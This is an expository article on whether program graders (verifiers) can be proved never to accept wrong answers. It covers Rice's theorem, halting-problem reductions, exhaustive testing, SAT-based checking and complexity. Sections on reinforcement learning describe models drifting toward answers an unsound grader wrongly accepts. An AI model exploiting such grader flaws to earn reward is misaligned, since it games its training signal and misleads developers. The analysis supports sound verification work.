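# Can a grader be proved never to accept a wrong answer?

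## What a grader is and what it means to call one sound

A grader is a program that takes an answer to a task and accepts or rejects it. Papers on AI training usually call a grader a verifier. Teachers use graders to mark programming exercises, researchers use them to score AI models on benchmarks, and AI developers use them to supply the reward when training language models on mathematics and code. Some graders only compare the submitted text with an answer key. Others simplify a formula, run a submitted program on tests, check a formal proof, or use another language model to judge the answer.

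Grading one answer takes one run of the program. Someone who relies on a grader usually also wants assurance that it will never accept a wrong answer. That assurance must cover inputs nobody has tried or thought of, so no single run can provide it. Whether it can be obtained another way is partly a question in the theory of computation.

### Definitions

Let *G* be the grader. Its answer space *A* is the set of all inputs that *G* can receive, which is usually larger than the task suggests. If the task asks for a whole number and *G* reads text from a language model, then *A* contains the empty text, numbers with a stray full stop, two numbers side by side, and pages of nonsense. Defining *A* as the whole numbers would leave out malformed inputs that a grader might accept. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, mentions language-model graders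 that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

The correct set *S* contains the answers that truly solve the task, whether or not a program can recognise them. It can differ from the answer key, which may contain errors or omit equivalent answers, such as 12/36 when the key lists 1/3. *S* also depends on how the designer defines the task. As Gupta and Joshi observe, if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right number at the end of a flawed derivation counts as wrong. A program that is sound when the designer wants only the number can therefore be unsound when the designer also wants a valid derivation.

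A grader is sound if the following holds:

> For every *x* in *A*, if *G* accepts *x*, then *x* is in *S*.

A grader *G* is sound if every answer it accepts is correct. A wrong answer that *G* accepts is an accepted error (a false positive in the training literature), and a single accepted error makes *G* unsound. When one grader grades answers to many questions, *x* stands for a question together with an answer, and the soundness claim covers every such pair.

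Completeness is the converse of soundness. *G* is complete if it accepts every *x* in *S*. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3. This mistake makes the checker incomplete but doesn't affect whether it is sound.

For example, in the task "name a prime factor of 91", *A* is the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and *S* contains 7 and 13.

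| What the grader accepts | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | no |
| every number | no | yes |
| 7 only | yes | no |
| 7 and 11 | no | no |
| 7 and 13 | yes | yes |

A grader that rejects every answer is sound but useless, so soundness alone does not make a grader good. Working graders, too, can reject wrong answers without being complete, that is, without accepting every correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave four mathematics graders correct answers rewritten in ways that could not change their mathematical meaning. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, so all four are incomplete. But the grader that accepted the fewest also accepted none of the wrong answers that Xin produced by shifting a correct whole number by one.

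Soundness depends only on what a grader accepts. If *G* crashes on *x* or runs forever, it has not made an accepted error, though it has lost some completeness if *x* was correct. Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, because otherwise a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would get a perfect score for rejecting them. One of the four graders returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten correct answers, but accepted every one that it judged. If the surrounding software turns a crash or a timeout into a pass, that software is part of *G*, and the crash or timeout counts as an acceptance.

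### Accepted now, accepted often, accepted ever

People often confuse three questions about a grader. The first is whether it accepts a particular answer, which one run settles, provided the run ends. The second is how often it accepts wrong answers. Cai and colleagues define this rate as the probability that the grader gives a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. The rate depends on both the grader and the distribution of answers, meaning which answers arrive and how often. The third is whether the grader accepts any wrong answer at all. Soundness is the universal claim that it accepts none, so it does not depend on the distribution.

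If *G* is sound, the rate is zero for every distribution, but a rate near zero for one distribution doesn't prove that *G* is sound. Suppose the correct answer is 10,000, the answer space is the whole numbers from one to a billion, and the grader accepts anything within 0.01% of the correct value. It then accepts 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001. If answers are drawn evenly from the whole space, the grader accepts about two wrong answers in a billion. Most engineers would treat that rate as zero, but the grader is still unsound. The rate also depends on drawing answers evenly. If the answers come from someone who tends to miscount by one, the same grader accepts nearly every mistake they make.

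This kind of fault exists in real code. One grader in Xin's audit compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. It accepted none of 1,081 off-by-one answers when the correct answer was below 10,000, and all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate was 16.0%, but Xin constructed these wrong answers, and a model should not be expected to produce them in the same proportions. Someone who tested the grader only on correct answers below 10,000 would have seen it accept no wrong answers in more than a thousand trials.

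### Why training makes the universal claim matter

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each question, a grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and a training algorithm makes answers like the rewarded ones more probable and the others less so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes three sources of reward: matching a known answer, running submitted code, and checking that the output has the required format. Developers like the method because it needs no human judge for each answer.

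A widely used algorithm of this type, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and weights each one by its reward minus the group's average reward, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. If the grader accepts a share *p* of the answers, with *p* strictly between 0 and 1, each accepted answer gets the weight √((1 − *p*)/*p*). This weight is 1 at *p* = 1/2 and about 10 at *p* = 1/100, so accepted answers are reinforced strongly when they are rare. The calculation does not depend on the correct set *S*. On a question that the model cannot yet solve, a single wrong answer accepted among a hundred attempts therefore gets the same weight of about 10 as a correct one would. Mroueh proves, under idealised assumptions, that GRPO raises the probability of a reward above its starting value, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the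 proof holds for any 0/1 reward, even if the grader accepts wrong answers.

So the model's answers drift towards whatever the grader accepts, and the rate of accepted errors changes as they do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in two models trained on sums of decimal numbers with a grader altered to accept near misses. By about step 50 of training, the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly every attempt earned the reward, so training had little to correct, and performance stalled below the level that the same models reached with an accurate grader. With other alterations, performance collapsed even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at first. Rare accepted errors did not always spread. Some rare trigger phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer during training and did no damage. The opposite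 fault, rejecting correct answers, mostly slowed learning.

Unlike noisy graders, these altered graders made errors that followed a pattern. Egashira and colleagues contrast such systematic errors with random ones, which occur regardless of what the answer contains, so a model can't learn anything from them. If a deterministic grader accepts a wrong answer, the error is always systematic, because the grader will accept that same answer every time.

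Soundness should cover every answer in *A*, even though the model will only ever produce some of them, because nobody knows in advance which answers it can come to produce after training has changed it. An accepted error that no model ever submits does no harm, but without that knowledge we can't tell which errors are harmless. A rate of accepted errors measured before training describes only the answers the model gave then, whereas soundness also holds for the answers it gives later.

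### Decidable questions and the halting problem

A program that decides whether a grader is sound would take *G* and descriptions of *A* and *S* as input and return yes or no. Explaining the obstacles to writing such a program requires some vocabulary from the theory of computation.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every instance. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable because an algorithm can check every smaller number as a possible divisor. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every yes in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* uses the older term "recursively enumerable".) If both a question and its opposite are semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because running the two procedures side by side until one finishes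 gives the answer.

The standard example of a question that is semi-decidable but not decidable is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Running the program can confirm that it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow. The proof that no method works in every case goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. If some program *H* always gave the right answer, one could write a program *D* that takes the text of any program, uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. *D* would run forever if *H* answered yes and stop if *H* answered no. When *D* is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if *H* answers that it stops, and stops if *H* answers that it runs forever. *H* is wrong about *D* in both cases, so no such *H* exists.

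The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that searches systematically for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops when it finds one. For more than three centuries, no mathematician could tell whether this program would ever stop. A similar program could search for wrong answers that a grader accepts, by running *G* on each answer in *A* and stopping at the first accepted answer that is not in *S*. If *G* always stops, and a program can tell whether an answer is in *S*, this search will find an error in any unsound grader in finite time. If *G* is sound and *A* is infinite, the search never stops, and however long it has run without finding an error, that does not prove *G* sound.

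It may still be possible to prove a particular grader sound. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it for every instance, but individual instances may still have proofs. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem shows that the program in the example never stops. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result from halting to nearly every question about what programs do, but it too rules out only methods that work for all programs.

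### Writing down *A*, *S* and *G*

Before asking whether an actual grader is sound, we should write down *A*, *S* and *G*. Writing down *G* means fixing the exact program, including the code that extracts the answer from the surrounding text, the versions and settings of its libraries, and what happens on a timeout. Naming the library is not enough. Xin found that two configurations of the same library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the same pairs of answers. Writing down *A* means describing what reaches that program, which for a language model is typically any text up to some length. *S* needs a description that does not mention *G*. If the only available description of a correct answer is "one that the grader accepts", then soundness holds by definition and is uninformative.

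Sometimes this exercise is enough to show that a grader is unsound, without running any tests. For the tolerance grader above, *S* contains only the number 10,000, but the description of *G* includes the phrase "within 0.01%", so the grader also accepts wrong numbers close to 10,000.

When a flaw, if there is one, is hard to see, it helps to ask whether the answer space is finite, whether the grader always stops, and whether *S* can be written formally enough for a proof to refer to it. If the answer space is finite, all the answers can in principle be listed, though the list may be far too long for any computer to work through. A grader that runs submitted programs without a time limit may not stop, and then even the question of whether it accepts one particular answer can remain open. *S* can be written formally for "a prime factor of 91", but nobody has managed it for "a persuasive essay",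 and until somebody does, there is no exact statement of soundness to prove.

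## Why no general procedure can certify graders

Even when *A*, *S* and *G* are written down exactly, there is no program *C* that can read the text of a grader and report in finite time whether it is sound, and do so for every grader. This is true even when the task is easy and the standard is precise, such as when the task is to name the number 42 and every other answer is wrong.

### Rice's theorem

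The impossibility is a case of the main theorem in H. G. Rice's *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). In today's terms, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property meets two conditions. The property must depend only on what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input, and some programs must have the property while others lack it.

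Many properties of a program depend on more than what it computes, and Rice's theorem does not apply to them. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, give a program's size and the number of steps it takes as examples. A programmer can change both without changing any output by adding lines that do nothing. An algorithm can easily check, for example, whether a grader is shorter than 1,000 lines.

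Soundness meets both conditions. If two graders accept the same answers, either both are sound or both are unsound, however differently their authors wrote them. The grader that rejects everything is sound, and the grader that accepts everything is unsound as soon as one wrong answer exists. So soundness is undecidable for every task that has a wrong answer. (If a task has none, every grader is sound and there is nothing to decide.)

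Rice wrote about sets of whole numbers and the programs that list their members. His result also applies to graders because a program can list the answers a grader accepts by running the grader on all possible answers in parallel. A grader is sound exactly when every answer on its list is in *S*.

Any programmer can write a sound grader for the number 42 in one line. But infinitely many other programs also accept 42 and nothing else, some for reasons that are very hard to see, and *C* would have to recognise them all.

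### The proof

A working *C* would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Let 42 be the only correct answer, and let *M* be any program with its input built in. The following steps would then determine whether *M* halts.

1. Write a grader *W* that accepts the answer 42 at once. On any other answer, *W* runs *M*, and if *M* ever finishes, *W* accepts the answer.
2. Give the text of *W* to *C* and wait for the verdict. By assumption, *C* always returns one. Nobody has to run *W* or *M*.
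3. If the verdict is "unsound", conclude that *M* halts. If it is "sound", conclude that *M* runs forever.

These conclusions hold because *M* either halts or runs forever. If *M* halts, *W* accepts every wrong answer, including 41, so it is unsound. If *M* runs forever, *W* accepts 42 and never finishes on any other answer. A run that never ends is not an acceptance, so *W* is sound. *C* would therefore decide the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so *C* cannot exist.

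The argument also works if *S* is some other set, even one that no program can recognise, as long as there is at least one wrong answer. We drop the opening check from *W*, which then accepts everything if *M* halts and nothing if it doesn't. Any program *C* that returns a verdict on every grader will get at least one verdict wrong, whether *C* is a theorem prover or a language model that reads source code.

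The grader *W* also shows that soundness is not even semi-decidable, meaning that no procedure can confirm every sound grader in finite time. A procedure that could would confirm that *W* is sound whenever *M* runs forever, so we would know that *M* never halts. If *M* does halt, we would find out by running it. Running the procedure and *M* in parallel would therefore again decide the halting problem.

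Rice proved more generally that if a semi-decidable property holds of a program that accepts nothing, it holds of every program. A grader that accepts nothing is sound, but not every grader is sound, so soundness can't be semi-decidable. A refinement by Norman Shapiro, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, helps to explain why. Any procedure that confirms a property does so after finitely many steps, so it can have considered only finitely many of the answers that the program accepts. A semi-decidable property must therefore also hold of every program that accepts those answers, whatever else it accepts. Soundness doesn't meet this condition, because an additional accepted answer can be wrong.

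### Graders that run forever and answers of any length

The grader *W* has no time limit, but most working graders do. Requiring a time limit does not by itself make the question decidable, and neither does restricting the possible answers to a short list, though the reasons differ.

With finitely many possible answers but no time limit on graders, deciding soundness still requires solving the halting problem. If the possible answers are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, for example, *W* is still a grader for this task, and it is still unsound exactly when *M* halts. Even if the only possible answers were 41 and 42, checking whether *W* accepts the wrong one would require knowing whether *M* halts.

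Suppose that every grader is time-limited, meaning that it always stops within a bound computed from the length of the answer, but that answers can have any length. Rice's theorem no longer holds as stated, because "accepts the answer 7" is a property that some time-limited graders have and others lack, and running a grader once on 7 decides whether it has the property. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, makes the same observation about primitive recursive functions, which are those a program can compute by fixing the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. They include every function that can be computed within a primitive recursive time bound, and any time limit that an engineer would set is of that kind.

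Rice extended his theorem to programs that always return a value, but those programs list the members of a set, one per call. If 7 has not appeared in the first million calls, it may still appear later. A time-limited grader has to give its verdict on 7 when it receives 7, so time-limited graders need a separate construction.

Let *T* be a grader for the same task, with 42 as the only correct answer. On receiving a text *x*, it does the following:

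1. If *x* is 42, accept.
2. Otherwise count the characters of *x*, and call the number |*x*|.
3. Run *M* for |*x*| steps. If *M* has halted by then, accept *x*; if not, reject *x*.

*T* always stops, after a time we can compute from the length of the answer. If *M* never halts, *T* accepts 42 and rejects everything else, so it is sound and complete. If *M* halts after *t* steps, *T* accepts every wrong answer with *t* or more characters. *T* is therefore sound exactly when *M* never halts, so a program that decided soundness for all time-limited graders would solve the halting problem.

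Matos uses the same technique in his proofs. He defines a function that returns 0 at step *t* if a given machine halts at that step, and 1 otherwise. Each value takes a limited time to compute, but deciding whether the function ever returns 0 is as hard as the halting problem. So no algorithm can confirm in finite time every case in which such a function never returns 0.

Accepted errors of this kind can be too long for any practical test to reach. *M* might be a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that Turing used in his proof. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay based on a conference talk, reports that a machine with six control states and two symbols can run for more than 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it halts. If we build *T* around the longest-running machine of this size that halts, the text of *T* is still short, but the shortest error it accepts has more than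 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ characters.

We also cannot compute, from a grader's text, a length beyond which wrong answers no longer need testing. Suppose some formula gave such a length for every time-limited grader. We could then run the grader on every wrong answer up to that length and declare it sound if it accepted none. This would decide soundness, which no procedure can do, so no such formula exists.

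Many graders extract or tidy an answer before judging it, and this step can affect whether the construction works. If the step can only produce one of the letters A to D, the rest of the grader has four possible inputs, however long the original text was. If it can produce infinitely many different texts, then for any given length, some of them are longer. The construction then works as before, with *T* counting the characters in the step's output instead of its input.

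Both difficulties disappear if the answer space is finite, the grader has a time limit, and we know which answers are correct. We can then run *G* on every wrong answer and wait for each run to end. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that exhaustive enumeration also decides other properties of behaviour for programs with a bound on both their steps and their possible states. In fact, only the set of wrong answers needs to be finite. If the task is to write any text except one forbidden word, a single run, on that word, shows whether a time-limited grader is sound.

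Every real computer has a finite memory, which makes it decidable whether a program running on it will stop, but a form of Turing's argument still limits how quickly such questions can be answered. Suppose a program *P* could tell, for every program, whether it stops within *n* steps, and never took more than *n* − 2 steps to do so. We could then write a program that runs *P* on itself, stops at once if *P* returns no, and runs for more than *n* steps if *P* returns yes. *P* would be wrong about this program in both cases. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives this argument as a sketch that ignores the time one program needs to simulate another, and concludes that no general method can predict what a program will do in less time than it takes to run it.

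### Searching for an accepted error

Even when soundness is undecidable, it may be possible to confirm that a grader is unsound. If *S* is decidable and *G* always stops, trying the answers one by one, say in order of length, will eventually find a wrong answer that *G* accepts, if there is one.

If *G* may run forever on some answers, a search that tries them one at a time may get stuck before it reaches the error. Dovetailing avoids this by dividing the running time among the answers. In round *n*, the search runs *G* on the first *n* answers for *n* steps each. If the 500th answer is wrong and *G* accepts it after 2,000 steps, the search finds this error in round 2,000, even if *G* runs forever on the 499 answers before it.

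So when *S* is decidable, unsoundness is semi-decidable but soundness is not. The search stops when it finds an error, and anyone can confirm the error by running *G* again on the same answer.

Access to source code does not help a general method certify graders, although reading an individual grader's code is often more informative than running it. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) cites a result from around 1960 by Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield and, independently, by Ceitin. For programs that stop on every input, an algorithm given the program's text can decide exactly the same properties of what the program computes as an algorithm that can only run it. An algorithm that can only run *G* must stop after finitely many runs, and *G* could still accept a wrong answer that the algorithm did not test.

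### When the answers are programs

Searching for errors requires recognising a wrong answer. This is easy if the correct answer is 42, but it can be impossible if the answers are programs and *S* contains those that behave in a certain way.

Logicians classify such questions by the pattern of "for every" and "there is" in their statement, provided that a program can check whatever follows these words. Semi-decidable questions, which make up the class Σ₁, have the form "there is an *n* such that ...". Their opposites, which make up the class Π₁, have the form "for every *n* ...". One level up, questions in Π₂ have the form "for every *m* there is an *n* such that ...". Dartmouth's *Chapter 7 Supplemental Notes* (2011) explain that several phrases of the same kind in a row count as one, so "for every answer and every number of steps" counts as a single "for every".

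The standard example of a Π₂ question is whether a program halts on every input, that is, whether for every input there is a number of steps within which the program stops. The table applies the same classification to soundness, on the assumption that a program can check whether a given output is right for a given input.

| Correct set *S* | What soundness claims | Class | Can a search confirm every accepted error? |
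|---|---|---|---|
| A decidable set, such as {42} | For every answer and every number of steps: if *G* accepts the answer within those steps, it is in *S* | Π₁ | Yes |
| Programs that never return a wrong output | For every program that *G* accepts, every input and every number of steps: the program does not return a wrong output within those steps | Π₁ | Yes |
| Programs that are correct and halt on every input | For every program that *G* accepts and every input, there is a number of steps within which the program returns a right output | Π₂ | No, only those that return a wrong output |
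| Programs that halt when started without input | For every program that *G* accepts, there is a number of steps within which it halts | Π₂ | No |

In all four rows, soundness is also complete for its class, meaning that an algorithm can translate any other question in the class into it. (For the decidable set, this requires that at least one wrong answer exists.) Soundness is therefore as hard as any question in its class, and rewording it cannot move it to an easier one.

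A search can find every accepted error in the second row, which may look harder than the first because no general procedure can decide whether a submitted program ever returns a wrong output. The search looks for programs that *G* accepts and runs them on more and more inputs, confirming an error when a wrong output appears. A submitted program that runs forever on every input is correct under this definition, because it never returns a wrong output.

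When *S* requires submitted programs to halt, running them can no longer confirm every error. Suppose a grader accepts one particular program text *p* and rejects everything else. This grader is simple and always stops quickly. If *S* contains the programs that are correct and halt on every input, the grader is sound exactly when *p* is such a program. *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete* (2024) describes determining whether *p* qualifies as the standard problem of safety verification and places it among the Π₂-complete questions. The difficulty comes entirely from *p*, so no time limit on the grader can remove it.

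Suppose a submission is correct if it is a program that halts. Let *M* now be a program that takes an input, and let a grader accept only the submissions "run *M* on 0", "run *M* on 1", "run *M* on 2" and so on. The grader is sound exactly when *M* halts on every whole number. Dartmouth's notes list the question of whether a program halts on every whole number as Π₂-complete.

*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) recalls that a Π₂-complete question never belongs to Σ₂, the class of questions of the form "there is an *m* such that for every *n* ...". Σ₂ contains every semi-decidable question and its opposite, so neither soundness nor unsoundness is semi-decidable in the last two rows of the table. Even if *G* has accepted a wrong answer and we can see that answer, the search may never establish that it is wrong.

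For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem runs forever. If the task is to write a program that halts, a grader that accepts this one has accepted a wrong answer. Running the program could never have shown that it doesn't halt, but we know this because Wiles proved the theorem.

Limiting submissions to a finite list does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the task is to write a program that halts, and only ten programs can be submitted. Checking a time-limited grader then requires knowing which of the ten halt. A correct table of which programs halt exists, but there is no general method for filling it in.

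Putting the time limit into the definition of *S* lowers soundness from Π₂ to Π₁. Suppose the task asks for programs that return a right output within a stated number of steps on every input. If a submitted program is too slow on some input, we can confirm this by running it on that input for that many steps. A search can therefore find any accepted error.

Limiting the grader's own running time has a similar effect on the question of whether a new grader gives the same verdicts as an old one that engineers trust, which they often face. Matos proves that the question whether two programs compute the same function is Π₂-complete for programs without a time limit. It is Π₁-complete for primitive recursive functions. So with time limits, a search will find any disagreement between the two graders, though no general method can confirm that they always agree. Time limits make no such difference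 to soundness with a decidable *S*, which is in Π₁ with or without them.

### Searching for a proof at the same time

A search for accepted errors can never confirm that a grader is sound, but a proof can. In a formal system, which consists of exact axioms and rules of deduction, a program can search for such a proof by listing every proof in order of length and checking what each one proves. For a decidable *S*, we can therefore run two searches side by side. One tries answers until it finds an accepted error, and the other goes through proofs until it finds a proof that *G* is sound.

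If the first search stops, *G* is unsound, and the wrong answer it accepted is the evidence. If the second search stops, *G* is sound, provided the formal system is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. If *G* did accept a wrong answer, the record of that run and the check that the answer is wrong could be turned into a formal proof that *G* is unsound. The system would then prove both that *G* is sound and that it is not.

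As long as neither search has stopped, we don't know whether the grader ever accepts a wrong answer. There may be an error that the search has not reached, a proof longer than those listed so far, or neither.

This last case must occur. If every sound grader had a soundness proof in the system, one of the two searches would always stop, because every unsound grader accepts some wrong answer. Together the searches would then decide soundness, which is impossible. So for every consistent formal system that can describe the runs of programs, there are sound graders whose soundness the system cannot prove. This is a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* derives the theorem from the halting problem in the same way, by listing proofs until one of them settles whether a given program stops.

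We can also write down a specific example. Most mathematics can be carried out in a system of axioms called ZFC. Let *M* be a program that lists the theorems of ZFC one by one and halts if it reaches a contradiction. We build the time-limited grader *T* around this *M*. If ZFC is consistent, *M* never halts and *T* accepts only the answer 42. But a proof in ZFC that *T* is sound would also prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof unless ZFC is inconsistent.

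This grader can be short. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a program that compiles to a Turing machine built on this principle, and Stefan O'Rear soon produced one with 1,919 states. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* compares O'Rear's machine to a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. Most mathematicians would still call *T* sound, because they believe ZFC is consistent. Adding this belief to ZFC as an axiom gives a stronger system that can prove *T* sound, but there are other sound graders that it cannot prove sound.

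For the Π₂ rows of the table, running an accepted program may never reveal that it is wrong, so we would instead search for a proof that some accepted program runs forever. This catches errors that running the programs would miss, such as accepting the Fermat program. But some programs run forever without any proof of it in the chosen system, and a grader that accepts one of them can be unsound without either search ever stopping. Consistency is also no longer enough to trust the proofs, because a consistent system can prove that a program halts when it never does. We must also assume that the system proves no false statements of this kind.

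### What the theorem does not exclude

Rice's theorem leaves the question open for any single grader. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, the theorem does not rule out a program that decides whether one particular function has the property. Such a program always exists for a single grader, because either "print sound" or "print unsound" is correct. We still have to find out which one is correct, and a proof about that grader can establish this. Rice made this reservation in 1953, writing that "there will exist special methods for particular functions."

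A program can also certify many graders if it can leave some undecided. Cousot and colleagues study programs that check a claim about another program and return either "true" or "don't know". Such a program is useful if "true" is always right, even if it often returns "don't know". Cousot and colleagues prove that a program whose "true" is always right can confirm every true claim about what programs compute only if each claim holds for all programs or for none. Soundness holds for some programs and not others, so every such program leaves some sound graders uncertified.

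For any program *V* that certifies only sound graders, we can construct a sound grader that *V* never certifies. Let *D* be a grader that accepts the correct answer, 42. On any other answer *x*, *D* runs *V* on *D*'s own text for |*x*| steps and accepts *x* if *V* has certified *D* by then. A program can obtain its own text by a standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's. If *V* ever certified *D*, then *D* would accept every sufficiently long wrong answer, so *V* would have certified an unsound grader. Since *V* certifies only sound graders, it never certifies *D*. Therefore *D* accepts only 42 and is sound.

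That argument proves that *D* is sound, for anyone who knows that *V* certifies only sound graders. We could therefore add *D* to *V* as a special case, but the same construction would then produce another sound grader that the improved program misses. This process never ends, although for any particular sound grader there is a cautious program that certifies it.

*W*, *T* and *D* are artificial. Each contains a program unrelated to the task, and nobody would write such a grader for real use. They show that hard cases exist, but not how common these are among the graders people write. The undecidability proof carries over to a restricted family of graders only if we can build something like *W* or *T* inside that family. We cannot do this if each grader in the family only compares the answer with a stored key and accepts an exact match. Such a grader is sound if its key is in *S*, which we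 can check when *S* is decidable.

Someone who writes a grader can therefore choose a form that permits a proof, or restrict the answers that reach it. Restricting the answers works even for *T*. If the surrounding software rejects every answer longer than 1,000 characters, we can run *M* for 1,000 steps. If *M* has not halted by then, *T* is sound.

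## Graders with finitely many possible answers

Suppose a task asks for three digits, from 000 to 999, and nothing else can reach the grader. If the grader is time-limited, we can certify it, even if its code is obscure, by running it on all 1,000 answers and checking that every answer it accepts is in *S*, the set of correct answers.

### Running the grader on every answer

The table shows how long this check takes at a million runs a second. Printable characters are the 95 characters on an English keyboard, including the space.

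| Possible answers | How many | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 32-bit numbers | 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| Five printable characters | 95⁵ ≈ 7.7 billion | 2.1 hours |
| Seven printable characters | 95⁷ ≈ 7.0 × 10¹³ | 2.2 years |
| 64-bit numbers | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| Ten printable characters | 95¹⁰ ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 million years |

More computing power raises the limit only a little. A thousand machines would still need 1,900 years for ten-character answers, and each further character multiplies the time by 95.

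Programmers use this method up to about 32 bits. The source code of the Rust programming language includes a test that goes through every 32-bit floating-point number. According to a comment in the code, the test takes about an hour and would be infeasible for any larger floating-point type. *Exhaustive test for atanf*, from the widely used compiler project LLVM, compares a 32-bit arctangent function with MPFR, a library for high-precision arithmetic.

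Checking a grader also requires a list of the correct answers, or a program that recognises them, to compare it with. If that program makes the same mistake as the grader, the check will miss it.

If a grader serves 10,000 questions with 1,000 possible answers each, checking all ten million pairs of question and answer takes ten seconds. The result does not cover questions added later.

### Searching with a SAT solver

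Larger answer spaces need a method that rules out many answers at once. A computer stores an answer as bits, and we can treat each bit as a variable that is true or false. We then write the statement "*G* accepts *x* and *x* is wrong" as a Boolean formula, which combines such variables with "and", "or" and "not". A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If it finds some, they encode a wrong answer that *G* accepts. If it proves that there are none, the formula is called unsatisfiable, and *G* is sound.

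For example, let the task be to name a prime number from 0 to 7. Three bits *a*, *b* and *c* represent the number 4*a* + 2*b* + *c*, so 6 is *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0. Suppose the grader accepts 2 and every odd number greater than 1. Its verdict and the set of wrong answers (0, 1, 4 and 6) become:

- *G* accepts: (*c* and (*a* or *b*)) or (not *a* and *b* and not *c*)
- *x* is wrong: (not *a* and not *b*) or (*a* and not *c*)

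The two lines cannot both be true. If *c* is true, the first line requires *a* or *b* to be true, and the second requires both to be false. If *c* is false, the first line requires *a* to be false and *b* to be true, and the second requires *a* to be true or *b* to be false. These two cases cover all eight answers, and a solver saves time on large formulas in the same way. If the programmer had forgotten to exclude 1, the formula would have one solution, *a* = 0, *b* = 0, *c* = 1, which represents the number 1. The original rule also fails if the task allows numbers up to 15, because it accepts 9 and 15.

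Software can generate such formulas automatically. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes CBMC, a tool that translates C programs into formulas. The paper's first example is a function that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer by changing the sign of negative numbers. CBMC turned the function, together with the requirement that the sign change never overflow, into a formula with 221 variables. A SAT solver took about 4 milliseconds to find the one input that violates the requirement, −2,147,483,648. Changing its sign causes an overflow because the largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. Trying every input at a million a second would take up to 72 minutes.

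To check a grader this way, we write a few lines of C that choose an arbitrary answer *x*, run *G* on it, and assert that *x* is in *S* if *G* accepted. CBMC then looks for a value of *x* that violates the assertion.

CBMC can report success without having checked anything. Kroening and colleagues' first run on the absolute-value function succeeded because the code contained no assertion. The same happens if no value of *x* meets the conditions the user sets. To catch this, we can also assert that *G* accepts nothing. If *G* accepts the correct answer, as it should, CBMC must report a violation.

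A formula has no loops, so CBMC replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. In one of Kroening and colleagues' examples, an error appears with two copies but not with one. CBMC can therefore also check that no input makes a loop run more times than the formula has copies. CPAchecker, a similar tool, does this in its bounded mode. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), it returns "true" only if it has unrolled every loop completely, and "unknown" if it has found no error but some loop could run longer. If the grader's running time and the length of answers are both limited, some number of copies is always enough, though the formula may be too large to solve.

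Many solvers can write out their proof that a formula has no solution, and a much simpler checker can verify that proof. We still have to trust the translation from program to formula.

### What the search costs in the worst case

A solver may take only milliseconds when answers are short and the grader is simple, but no known method is fast for all graders. Researchers usually make this precise by describing *G* and *S* as circuits, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a fixed number of input bits. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description.

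If *G* is unsound, a single wrong answer that it accepts proves this, and checking that answer takes one run of each circuit. Problems whose "yes" answers have such short, quickly checkable evidence form the class NP, so deciding whether *G* is unsound is in NP. Deciding whether *G* is sound is the opposite problem, which puts it in coNP. It is also coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP.

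To prove completeness, we turn any formula φ with *n* variables into a grader. The answers are rows of *n* + 1 bits, and the only correct one is all zeros. The grader accepts this row and any row that starts with 1 and continues with values that make φ true. It is therefore sound exactly when no values make φ true. Building the grader takes little longer than writing down φ, so a fast soundness check would let us quickly decide whether any given formula can be made true. That would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false.

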